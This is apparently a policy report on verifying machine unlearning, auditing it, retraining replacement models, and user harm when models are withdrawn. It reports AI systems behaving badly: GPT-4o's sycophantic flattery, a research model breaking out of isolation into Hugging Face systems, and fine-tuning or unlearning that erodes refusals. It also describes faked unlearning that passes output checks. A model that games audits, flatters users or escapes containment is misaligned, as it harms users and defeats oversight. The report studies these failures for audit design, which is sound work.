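Every test of a model's answers assumes that they come unaltered from the model. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, faked unlearning in an image classifier. For requests to remove individual pictures, their method leaves the model unchanged. It recognises the pictures named in the request and substitutes the kind of answer the model gives to similar pictures from outside the training data. For requests to remove a whole category, it adjusts only the classifier's last layer. Three standard checks of outputs accepted 97.7% of the fakes for individual pictures and 97.0% of those for categories.

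The researchers' alternative compares the internals of the original and unlearned models. It measures which units respond to a removed picture, how far the picture's representation has moved, which other pictures lie near it, and how closely it fits its old category. The inspector repeats the measurements on pictures the developer was supposed to keep. To pass, the model must show a clearly larger change for the removed pictures on at least two of the four measures. This check was correct for 98.9% of category requests and 94.9% of individual ones, and it caught over 99% of the fakes.

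However, a developer can pass the check after doing only part of the work. When Zhou and colleagues removed three quarters of the requested data, the check accepted 84% of the category requests and 65% of the individual ones. It also requires the original model and a trustworthy way to read the internals of both that model and the unlearned one. The researchers tested it only on image classifiers.

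For language models, Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, want developers to supply evidence of their own. The developer calculates how much less likely an answer has become:

G = average over the answer's words of (log p₀ − log p₁)

where p₀ is the original model's probability for a word and p₁ the unlearned model's. If G is large for the removed data and near zero for everything else, the change was well aimed. The researchers tried eleven methods on models with 1 to 8 billion weights. None did well on this measure while also forgetting the data, keeping its other abilities and hiding from outsiders what it had removed.

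Tiwary and colleagues' remedy shows why a court should ask how a developer produced its evidence. If a method leaves G too small, they train the model to raise G to 6, which makes each word about 400 times less likely on average. A large G is then mainly evidence that the developer trained for it. The finished service also drafts its answers with the original model and uses the unlearned one only to reject drafts that would reveal removed data. They report better scores this way, but the original weights stay in use, so for an order that covers the weights, the unlearned model is only an output filter.

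### What the new model can reveal about the old data

Even a successful deletion can expose what the developer deleted. *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes attacks that detect that someone's record was removed, attacks that reconstruct the record, and attacks that extract remaining knowledge of it. Many of these attacks compare the model before unlearning with the model after it.

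*Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that identified which category of images a model had unlearned, using only the model left after unlearning. The paper tested five unlearning methods on four small image datasets. A category reveals much less than a patient's record, but a competitor could still learn from it which customer or product a company had dropped.

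Exact retraining does not remove this risk if somebody still has the old model. *Breaking the Gold Standard* (Wu and Pang, 2025) extracts removed text by comparing a language model with its retrained successor, and demonstrates this on simulated medical diagnoses. Anyone who kept an earlier download of an open-weight model such as Apertus could attempt the same comparison.

Inspectors therefore need to know who holds earlier versions. They also need the original model for several of these tests, so an order to destroy it immediately would weaken the inspection. A reasonable compromise is to store the original securely, let only the inspectors use it, and destroy it when the inspection ends.

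### How often to inspect

*Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) treats compliance as a game between an auditor and a company that runs an AI model. The company chooses ε, which measures how thoroughly it unlearns. A smaller ε means more thorough unlearning but a less accurate model, and the loss of accuracy grows with the share of data removed. The auditor chooses *m*, the number of tests. Each test costs *c*, and if the company fails any of them, it must pay a fine *p* and unlearn the data properly. The company wants to keep its model accurate and avoid the fine. The auditor wants thorough unlearning, but also wants the income from fines to exceed the cost of testing.

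The chance that the company fails is

1 − ξᵐ · e^(−mε)

where ξ is slightly below 1 to allow for false alarms. With ξ at 0.99, five tests catch a company with an ε of 1 over 99% of the time, and one with an ε of 0.1 about 42% of the time. In the researchers' simulations, 0.1 is also the level that a company must reach after failing. A company that already met the standard would therefore fail nearly half of such audits, which seems a poor rule for a real regulator.

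If the company doesn't know how many tests to expect, and one ignores false alarms, the auditor's best number is

m = (1/ε) · ln(pε/c)

as long as pε is greater than c. Otherwise testing does not pay. Suppose the fine is 20 times the cost of a test. At an ε of 0.1, the auditor should run about seven tests, which detect the violation half the time. At an ε of 1, three tests detect it 95% of the time. Careless unlearning is easier to spot, so the auditor can catch more of it with less work.

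The paper concludes that as people request more deletions, companies unlearn less thoroughly to protect their models' accuracy. Yet if fines are high and requests are already numerous, the auditor should inspect less often as requests increase. If fines are low or requests are few, it should inspect more often. Lin and colleagues see a similar pattern in China, which has reduced its audits, and in some EU countries, which have increased them, but they offer this comparison only as an illustration.

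A regulator should be careful with this advice, because the auditor in the model saves money by inspecting less, while the people who asked for deletion get weaker unlearning. The advice also depends on the auditor valuing income from fines, which a privacy regulator or court shouldn't do. It is easier to apply the finding that raising fines beyond a certain level hardly improves compliance.

The researchers also find that the auditor always does better overall by announcing the number of tests in advance. In simulations, this raised the auditor's payoff by up to 2,549% and the company's by up to 75%, compared with their payoffs when the auditor ignored how companies would react. But an auditor that cares mostly about income would announce fewer tests, and companies would unlearn less. A court could announce a demanding schedule of tests and still keep the questions secret.

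The simulations used a model with 7,850 weights that recognises handwritten digits, and an unlearning method with a formal guarantee that isn't available for large language models. They also assumed that the tests are independent of each other, which is doubtful because faked unlearning that passes one test of the model's answers will probably pass the next ten. An auditor with money for ten tests would learn more from using several different kinds than from repeating one.

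### Refusals, honesty and general ability

*From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) gives the clearest warning about safeguards. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas. Earlier researchers had produced it by training models to write insecure code, and Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues asked whether unlearning could cause it too.

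In one experiment, researchers collected refusals to 637 prompts about safety from two models with about 7 billion weights each, Mistral and Qwen. They used negative preference optimization (NPO) to make the models unlearn those refusals, and measured how often the models still refused requests on other subjects. To try to preserve refusals on those other subjects, they repeated the unlearning while also training the models on examples of proper refusals there.

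| | Mistral: before | After | With remedy | Qwen: before | After | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety refusals (the target) | 94% | 37% | 41% | 98% | 18% | 16% |
| Cybersecurity refusals | 67% | 10% | 70% | 93% | 13% | 55% |
| Bias refusals | 97% | 40% | 57% | 100% | 62% | 70% |
| Medical and legal refusals | 46% | 17% | 26% | 42% | 33% | 38% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 59% | 58% | 58% | 72% | 72% | 70% |

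The model's score on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, barely changed, partly because the researchers stopped training before the score fell by more than 3%. A developer under a court order would probably do the same, and if it checked only MMLU, it would not learn that its model now refused far fewer requests about hacking.

The remedy fully restored Mistral's cybersecurity refusals but only partly restored its others. The damage also varied by subject. When the researchers removed cybersecurity refusals instead, Mistral's safety refusals fell from 94% to 64%, but its bias refusals hardly changed. The damage tended to spread to subjects the model represented similarly in its early layers. A developer could measure this overlap beforehand and protect the subjects most at risk.

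Mushtaq and colleagues removed refusals rather than documents, so their figures don't apply directly to a chatbot that must forget patients' records. The figures are most relevant when the disputed data includes safety training, as when a company has fine-tuned its model on refusals copied from a competitor. The study also measured only refusals, which is narrower than measuring misalignment in general.

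Removing knowledge can also affect a model's honesty. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) removed hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity from two 7-billion-weight models by pushing their internal representations in a chosen direction. In one of the models, Zephyr, pushing in a random direction left the score on a test of truthfulness almost unchanged, moving it from 55.0% to 55.9%. Pushing towards a direction associated with truth raised the score to 62.3%, and removing that direction lowered it to 40.0%. All three versions lost much of the hazardous knowledge.

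The random direction is the usual choice, so the result for honesty is fairly reassuring. It still reduced general ability. Zephyr's MMLU score fell from 58.4% to 55.9%, and the other model, Mistral, fell from 59.6% to 53.6%. Other directions changed how the models judged the mood of a text. When the researchers pushed Zephyr towards the positive, its success at recognising negative passages fell from 82.5% to 43.9%. Dang and colleagues point out that someone could misuse this control, and testing only for the removed knowledge would not reveal it. A developer could also use the control to help preserve honesty, by choosing a direction that does so and then confirming the result.

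### Results an auditor should demand

1. Proof that every result describes the same weights, such as a digital fingerprint of the file, with separate results for the bare model and for the product with its filters.

2. Scores for the original, unlearned and retrained models on questions that the developer had not seen, including reworded ones. If no retrained model exists, the developer should provide results from a pair of small models.

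3. The share of questions that reveal removed material after one attempt and after many, with the same figures for the retrained model and a sample of the answers themselves.

4. Scores after brief training on related material and after compression to 8 and 4 bits, again for both models.

5. A comparison of the models' internals that the auditor runs, using retained examples that the auditor picks.

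6. Any claimed value of ε, the proof behind it, and the result of an attempt to disprove it.

7. A list of all surviving earlier versions and detachable modules, who holds them and when the developer will destroy them.

8. Refusal rates before and after for each dangerous subject, along with honesty, bias, general ability and wrongful refusals of harmless requests. Each needs its own limit, because an average could hide a collapse in one subject.

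9. The number of unlearning attempts the developer made and how it chose the final one. Among twenty attempts, one may pass a test by luck, so the auditor should save some questions for the chosen version.

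## Training and testing a replacement model

A developer has to train a replacement if the order requires it to delete the model, or if an unlearned model fails its inspection. It can reuse its software, its lawful data and most of its test questions, but not the old model's trained refusals or test results. For a leading company, time is usually a bigger obstacle than money.

### What a leading training run costs and how long it takes

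The most expensive training run up to July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023, according to estimates from the research institute Epoch AI that Poleg charts in *The price of the frontier*. The estimates cover hardware and energy but not salaries. An older Epoch AI study of 45 leading models found that costs were rising 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would have grown about eighteenfold since GPT-4, so the rise may have slowed, but the estimates are too rough to be sure.

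A developer that retrains a model doesn't have to repeat the research behind it. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training runs of all the models it released. Most of the rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released. Final runs were also a minority of spending at two smaller Chinese companies, at about 23% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12% of Z.ai's $216 million. A developer that already knows which design worked can go almost straight to the final run, unless the disputed data was such a large share of the total that the old settings no longer suit what remains.

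Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. That is about $109 million a day, so a $500 million training run would cost less than five days' spending. But those computers are already serving customers and training other models, so the developer would have to interrupt some of that work.

A developer would find it harder to get more time. Epoch AI calculates that the training time of leading language models has multiplied by about 1.4 each year since 2020. It also estimates that a run longer than about nine months is uneconomic, because a developer that started later would have better chips and methods. If the trend continues, leading developers will reach that limit around 2027, with a range of 2025 to 2029. Nine months is three times as long as the FTC gave Everalbum and Ring.

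### What carries over at each step

The table follows the work in order. Red-teaming, the sixth step, means having people or programs attack a model deliberately to find its weaknesses.

| Step | What carries over | What the developer must do again |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the data | Lawful sources and filtering software | Find the disputed data, its copies and any synthetic text derived from it |
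| Retrain | Code, design and settings; an earlier saved state, if it predates the disputed data | The run itself, from that saved state or from random weights |
| Repeat safety training | Rules of behaviour and examples written by people | The training, and perhaps any examples that the old model wrote |
| Refit classifiers | Classifiers trained on lawful data | Adjust them to the new model's answers |
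| Test | Questions, grading software and a list of known failures | Obtain every result afresh |
| Red-team | Attack methods and the testers' experience | Attack the new model and the product around it |
| Release in stages | Monitoring tools and account checks | Observe how the model behaves in real use |

The old model is most likely to influence the new one during safety training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company fine-tunes a base model on ideal responses "written by humans or existing models". If the old model wrote some of those responses, the replacement might be tainted under the FTC's older wording. The developer can avoid this by using responses written by people or by a model that was never trained on the disputed data.

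Refitting a classifier is quick by comparison. Anthropic had a new one ready for Fable 5 when its nineteen-day suspension ended.

Experience with the old model also helps testers decide where to look. The sources for risk assessments in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework include insights from other deployed models, monitoring after release and investigations of serious incidents. If users found a way to make the old medical chatbot recommend a dangerous dose, testers should try it on the new one first. This would show whether the new chatbot has the same weakness, though not whether it resists other attacks.

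### How harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals

A developer short of time may fine-tune an older model or an open-weight one instead of training from scratch. Any business customers that fine-tuned the withdrawn model for their own work will want to do the same with the replacement. Either kind of fine-tuning can make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even if the new data contains nothing harmful.

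In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured how often 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, with 8 to 32 billion weights, answered harmful requests. They trained most versions with a small LoRA adapter on only 1,600 examples. They then sent each version 288 harmful requests and had another AI model judge whether it complied. In 84 of the 138 versions, the share of harmful requests answered rose by at least 10 percentage points.

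The kind of data made a large difference. These are the results for seven of the models, with three adapters trained for each model on each dataset:

| Training data | Versions with weaker refusals | Change in harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, general instructions | 21 of 21 | Median rise of 22 points |
| Dolly, general instructions | 18 of 21 | Median rise of 22 points |
| Code-Alpaca, programming tasks | 15 of 21 | Median rise of 15 points |
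| GSM8K and MedQA, mathematics problems and medical exam questions | 3 of 42 | A few points, except for rises of 23 to 35 in one model trained on GSM8K |

Llama-3.1-8B originally answered 0.7% of the harmful requests. After training with an adapter on the instruction or programming data, its versions answered 34% to 59%. When the researchers adjusted all the weights instead, the versions answered 53.5% to 84.4%. After Alpaca training, the model began to answer a request for instructions on robbing a bank with advice on planning the heist. It still refused that request after training on the mathematics problems.

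Cao and colleagues also tested whether the weakened models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. For each original model they built probes, simple formulas that classify a request from the model's internal numbers, and applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last word of the request, the probes classified at least 97.7% of requests correctly in every version. At the last position before the answer, they missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the versions with weaker refusals. So the models still represented a request as harmful but were less likely to refuse it.

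This is encouraging because a developer may be able to repair the model just by restoring the link between recognising a request and refusing it. A monitor that reads the model's internals at the end of the request might also still work after fine-tuning. But the probes were less accurate on requests from sources they had not been fitted to, and the experiment did not test them on deliberately disguised requests.

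Two versions trained on the same data can also differ in how often they give harmful answers. Changing only the random seed, which affects details such as the order of the examples, typically moved the share of harmful answers by 5 percentage points, and once by 26. A developer should therefore test the version it plans to release, not another trained the same way. It should also test early in the training run, because the share of harmful answers rose by 9 points in the first 25 of 200 steps, out of an eventual 22.

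### The GPT-4o update and its rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, markedly sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a few days of this behaviour could affect many people.

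OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on its own. One was a new reward signal (a score that training pushes the model to raise) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Suppose, for example, that an honest answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, at 0.80 to 0.66. If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.75 to 0.65, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

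The update did well in automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and its safety tests concentrated on malicious users. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company released the update because the users' response was positive. It later called this the wrong decision.

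OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear. That night the company changed the instructions added to every conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI could return to the earlier version of GPT-4o because it still had the weights and a year's experience of serving the model. If a court had required OpenAI to destroy that version when it released the new one, its only options would have been to rely on the changed instructions, move users to another model, or withdraw the service while it trained another version. Suno took a similar risk when it retired all its old models on the day it launched v6. If a deletion order concerns only training data, the developer should ask to keep the old weights offline for a few weeks after the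 replacement reaches all its users.

### Whether more time would have helped

Commercial pressure already limits how much work developers do before a release. OpenAI used less computing power to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI suggests that market pressure probably deterred the company from spending more time on training. This is an outsider's inference, and it concerns training rather than testing, but it illustrates how a legal deadline could limit work on a replacement when the original model has already been taken off the market.

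Lack of time does not fully explain the failures developers have described. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that a model trained for long-running tasks had failed during limited use by staff, in new ways that the company's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from what it had learned. As with GPT-4o, running the old tests for another month would probably have found nothing, because they did not cover the right problem.

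Extra time helps if the developer uses it to follow up a tester's suspicion or to let a small group use the model for longer. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI planned to let some volunteers try models before release, and promised to block a launch over problems such as deception even if measurements looked good. A company that must switch off the old model on a fixed date can still block the replacement's launch, but its users would then be left without the service or on a fallback model.

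### How much evidence a shorter test provides

Suppose a model fails on a fraction *p* of dangerous requests, and a tester tries *n* of them, chosen independently and at random. The chance that the tester finds no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest failure rate still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence, one sets this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

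The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Tests, all passed | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Chance of missing a real failure rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 97% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 74% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

If the old model passed 3,000 tests and its replacement has passed 300, the replacement may be just as safe, but the developer can't rule out a failure rate ten times as high. For every 100,000 dangerous requests, the developer can rule out more than about 100 harmful answers from the old model, but can only rule out more than about 1,000 from the replacement.

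A computer can ask 3,000 short questions and grade the answers in hours, so a developer can quickly replace evidence from such tests. Tests by experts take longer, and a hurried developer is most likely to cut them. If each one takes an hour, ten experts working 40 hours a week would need seven and a half weeks for 3,000 tests but less than a week for 300.

The developer might argue that the old results should still count, since it built the replacement in a similar way. If an auditor counted each of the 3,000 old tests as a tenth of a new one, the replacement would have the equivalent of 600 clean tests and a limit of 0.5%. But the auditor would have to choose that fraction by judgment. Cao and colleagues trained two versions with the same recipe, and the results differed by 26 points. That is a reason to choose a low fraction, or to ignore the old results until the new model has produced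 similar ones.

The formula also assumes that the tests are independent. If a tester writes 30 requests and rewords each a hundred times, the 3,000 results may provide little more evidence than 30 independent tests would. And if the tester finds a failure and the developer retrains the model to correct it, the weights change and the count of tests has to start again from zero.

### Reviews and legal duties before release

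OpenAI introduced stricter reviews after one of its research models broke out of isolation in July 2026 and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out three stages: research, use by staff and release to the public. The company must review both the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) explains.

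During research, OpenAI relies on isolation and monitoring because a model at that stage hasn't finished its safety training. Before staff can use the model in ordinary work, OpenAI tests whether it evades restrictions and how easily monitors can follow its reasoning. The company also replays records of earlier programming work to see how the model behaves. OpenAI required such an alignment test before staff could use its Astra model more widely. Before public release, OpenAI runs broader tests and automated attacks, arranges outside testing for the most capable models, and reviews any alarms the model set off while staff were using it.

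These reviews can delay a model. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety oversight committee, testified that the committee had twice formally requested a delay, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). OpenAI also stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks in the summer of 2026, and halted the training and testing of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 after another breach of isolation. Two such pauses would use up about 25 days of a ninety-day deadline. They also point to a risk that the developer would avoid by keeping the old model, since training a replacement means running a powerful model without its full safety training.

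A California law, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to TensorFeed, the developer must publish a report before releasing such a model. The report covers the model's uses and restrictions, summarises the assessment of catastrophic risks, and describes the role of any outside evaluators. A replacement trained from scratch needs its own report, even if the product keeps its name. The strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and a violation can cost up to $1 million.

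SB 53 requires disclosure but not approval, so a developer could comply by truthfully describing a short assessment, as long as it followed its own published safety framework. Many replacements will fall below the law's compute threshold. The hypothetical model with the ninety-day deadline needed 6 × 10²⁴ operations, about a seventeenth of that threshold, so its developer could rush out a replacement without having to publish any report under the law.

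Developers who sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice agree to provide a safety report on a model with systemic risk before it goes on the market. OpenAI (2026) published its governance framework in May to explain how its practices fit both the code and the Californian law. Two more state laws take effect at the start of 2027. New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 will add annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An annual audit might come months after a replacement's release, so the 72-hour reports are more likely to reveal a serious fault in a rushed model early.

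### Could a forced replacement be safer?

A replacement can benefit from methods that did not exist when the developer trained the old model. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process after April 2025, and it built further tests after its long-running model failed in 2026. A replacement trained now would go through both sets of tests, neither of which a chatbot from early 2025 had before its release. Fable 5 also resisted an automated attacker better than Anthropic's earlier public models. An order to replace a model that its developer has neglected for years may bring users improvements they would otherwise never have received.

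But newer models are not always safer. The GPT-4o update was worse than the version before it, and Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than other recent Claude models on single harmful requests. Most of the successes also come from models that companies released when they judged them ready, so they are a poor guide to a model that must be ready by a court's deadline.

Better methods are a reason to update a model, but not necessarily to destroy it. A deletion order with a short deadline prevents the developer from testing an improved version while the old one stays in service, and from returning to the old one if the new one fails. Such an order does the least harm if the developer is already well into testing a successor trained without the disputed data, because it then only brings forward a change the developer was about to make.

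## Protecting users when a model is withdrawn

Testing a replacement protects the people who will use it, but the change can still hurt those who relied on the old model. They may lose a tool they work with or what they regard as a friend or partner. Much of the evidence comes from Italy, whose data protection authority acted against two chatbots in early 2023. OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o, which no authority ordered, adds evidence about users' attachment to a model.

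### Replika after the Italian order

Replika is an app that gives each user an AI companion that can act as a friend, partner or mentor. On February 2, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika's American developer, Luka, to stop processing the data of users in Italy, according to *Italian DPA Clamps Down on ‘Replika’, An AI Conversational Agent*. The regulator thought the chatbot's replies endangered children and emotionally vulnerable people. Luka had 20 days to explain what it had done about this, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued provisional order banning Luka/Replika from processing Italian users' data*.

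Luka responded by tightening its age checks and removing erotic role-play, a feature for paying subscribers. Companions that had flirted with their users now replied "let's change the subject". The order prompted the change but covered only people in Italy. Luka chose to make the change worldwide and without warning, so the regulator is not to blame for all the distress that followed.

De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, studied 12,793 posts from Replika communities on Reddit in January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141. Part of that increase came from people posting more overall, but the negative share also rose, from roughly 25% to 38%. There was no similar shift in the same weeks of 2022 or after a later Replika update.

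The researchers also searched for mentions of mental health, such as "I want to die" and "I feel alone". Posts with such phrases rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of all posts. The starting share was very small, though, and keyword matches can be misleading. Of 100 posts the researchers read that related to serious mental health effects, 34 explicitly described such struggles and 32 blamed changes in Replika. De Freitas and colleagues call this part of their work correlational. It doesn't measure how many users became ill, or how people who never post on Reddit reacted.

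Seven weeks after the removal, Luka let users who had joined before February restore their old companions. To test the value of that option, De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update and rate how much they would mourn, on a scale of 100. Being able to restore the old version reduced the mourning participants expected but didn't eliminate it. If the update made the companion cold, the average rating was 51 without the option and 39 with it. If the companion hadn't changed, the average was 8 without the option and 16 with it, perhaps because the offer made participants suspect a hidden change.

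An improved model can cause grief too. In another experiment, participants who imagined that their companion had become much better at language had a mourning score of 21, compared with 14 for no change. The score rose to 40 when the improved companion could also love hundreds of other users at once. The updates were imagined, but the results suggest that developers can't rely on better test scores to make users welcome a replacement.

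Replika's change blocked one kind of conversation but left the app running, much as an output filter does. So a filter may preserve a model's safety evidence and still feel to users like a withdrawal.

### What makes a withdrawal worse

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 cases in which a company changed or ended an AI companion. Safety or compliance was a reason for 15 of them. In 20 cases the company did not explain the change adequately beforehand, and in 22 it offered no practical help, such as a way to save conversations.

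For 19 of these events, the researchers analysed about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after it. Software classified each one for signs of anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness or suicidal thoughts. In simplified form, the model for the expected level on day t is

a + b·t + c·x + D·(θ + ψ·t)

Here a is the community's usual level and b is its existing trend. The term c·x adjusts for the same measure on three unrelated forums, about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa. D is 0 before the change and 1 from day 0 onwards, so θ is the immediate jump and ψ is the change in the daily trend. The levels are log odds, so a jump of θ multiplies the odds by e^θ.

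On average, the odds of a post expressing anxiety rose by 10.1%, stress by 5.8% and suicidal thoughts by 11.5%. If 2% of posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before, an 11.5% rise in the odds would bring the figure to about 2.2%. Stress then declined by about 0.4% a day relative to the earlier trend. At that rate, the initial rise in stress would disappear in roughly fifteen days.

The effects depended on the kind of change and how the company handled it. Changes that removed something users needed to sustain the relationship raised the odds of suicidal expression by a further 46% compared with other changes. If the company offered no practical help, the odds of loneliness rose by a further 49%. Poor communication had no detectable immediate effect, but the trend in depression afterwards was worse by about 1.4% a day.

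These estimates are uncertain, and for several of them, including the average rise in suicidal expression, the 95% interval includes zero. Except for cases where users lost access completely, the researchers generally chose events that had provoked complaints, which probably makes a typical change look worse than it is. The results describe what communities wrote, not diagnoses. They are still a good reason to offer practical help, such as letting users export their conversations, which costs little compared with retraining a model.

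### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

The Italian authority blocked ChatGPT at the start of April 2023 because it saw no legal basis for OpenAI's mass collection of personal data for training. Access returned on April 28, after OpenAI addressed the authority's concerns. Because the ban was sudden and applied to one country, economists could compare Italians with their neighbours.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) gave the first estimate, reporting that Italian programmers' output had fallen by about 50% over two business days. The figure was based on software releases, which are rare, and covered only programmers who listed an employer or other organisation. Kreitmeir and Raschky have since replaced the paper.

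The new version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), tracks more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compares the four working days before Italy's ChatGPT ban with the four after it, for users in Italy and in Austria, France and Spain. Overall output did not change significantly, but the chance that a user resolved a reported problem on a given day fell by 0.45 percentage points, against an average of 1.4%. Less experienced users were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days of the ban, possibly because they no longer had to correct ChatGPT's mistakes.

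Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, reached a different result by looking at four months of activity. They compared 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban until four weeks after it ended. Losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4% and the use of new programming languages by 8.4%. When access returned, activities such as reviewing other people's code rose by 9.6%.

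Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days is too short to capture work that goes through cycles of design, coding and testing. That could explain the difference in overall output, but the studies also disagree about beginners, who gained the most from ChatGPT in the longer study. The longer study is the better guide to a withdrawal lasting weeks. Both studies cover ChatGPT as it was in early 2023, when it was much worse at programming than current models, so losing a model today could disrupt far more work.

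Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found that Italian firms highly exposed to generative AI lost about 9% of their market value during the ban, relative to less exposed firms. Smaller and newer companies did worse. These losses reflect the fears of investors who could not know that the ban would last only four weeks.

The ban also affected the supply of information. *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, a later article by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, reports that financial analysts in Italy used less AI and issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies. Similar delays could be a safety failure in a hospital or a team defending a network, though a missing forecast or a delayed program is not.

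### The removal, return and retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. It still had the old weights, as in the April rollback, and after protests it temporarily restored the model for paying users. In early 2026 it announced that software developers would lose access in February, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026). Do and colleagues classify the 2025 removal as product development, and OpenAI also chose the later retirement itself. These events show how people react to losing a model, but they are not examples of harm from a legal order.

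Many users treated GPT-4o as an individual. One person quoted in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) saw ChatGPT as only the way to reach a companion named Rui, and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Others credited the model with helping them through anxiety or depression. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compares Japanese and English comments, includes more practical complaints from users who thought GPT-5 reasoned less reliably and wanted a choice.

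The protest grew into a campaign called Keep4o. Of the posts that researchers could classify in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), 30% were about experiences with GPT-4o or trust in OpenAI, another 11% were about organising the campaign, and almost 10% were about users' rights and AI governance. Users also discussed notice periods, the pace of retirement and whether the replacement was ready. People who join a campaign to save a model are more attached to it than most, so these percentages can't be generalised to all ChatGPT users.

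### Where people go instead

Some people try to regain access to a withdrawn model. On the first working day of the Italian ban, searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on Google's relative scale. Kreitmeir and Raschky put the average increase over that week at 21 points. The number of people using Tor bridges, which disguise internet traffic and are hard to block, rose by about 9%. People who searched for VPNs didn't necessarily reach ChatGPT, but anyone who did was using the same model with the same safeguards.

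Others had legal substitutes, since GitHub Copilot, Claude and Google's Bard remained available in Italy. Bonabi and colleagues concluded that neither switching nor VPNs had much effect on their results, which suggests that substitutes did not fully make up for the loss.

China's rules for AI services that simulate human relationships took effect on July 15, 2026. They ban virtual partners and relatives for minors, but not for adults. Several companies closed the feature that let users create their own characters, while other companion services stayed open with new restrictions. *When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does not claim that the rules caused the closures.

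| Service | Character feature closed | Conversation records |
|---|---|---|
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | June 30 | Users had to copy them beforehand |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | July 15 | Readable in the app until October 15, according to the notice |
| Qianwen (Alibaba) | July 10 or 15; reports differ | Users had to export or copy them beforehand |

Yuan and colleagues analysed 89 posts on the social network RedNote and more than 3,400 comments and replies. Some people moved their companions to another service, including Maoxiang, which is owned by the same company as Doubao and was recommended in Doubao's notice for creating new characters. Others connected a model to their own software or tried to run one at home, but one person who was advised to do this replied, "I do not have a computer".

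Running a model at home gives a user the most control and probably the fewest safeguards. The Chinese rules require providers to identify minors and to remind users after every two hours of continuous use. A private copy of an open-weight model has no provider to do either, or to notice if a companion encourages someone to harm themselves. Maoxiang, by contrast, reportedly had a mode for minors and two-hour reminders, so users who moved there might have been about as well protected as before.

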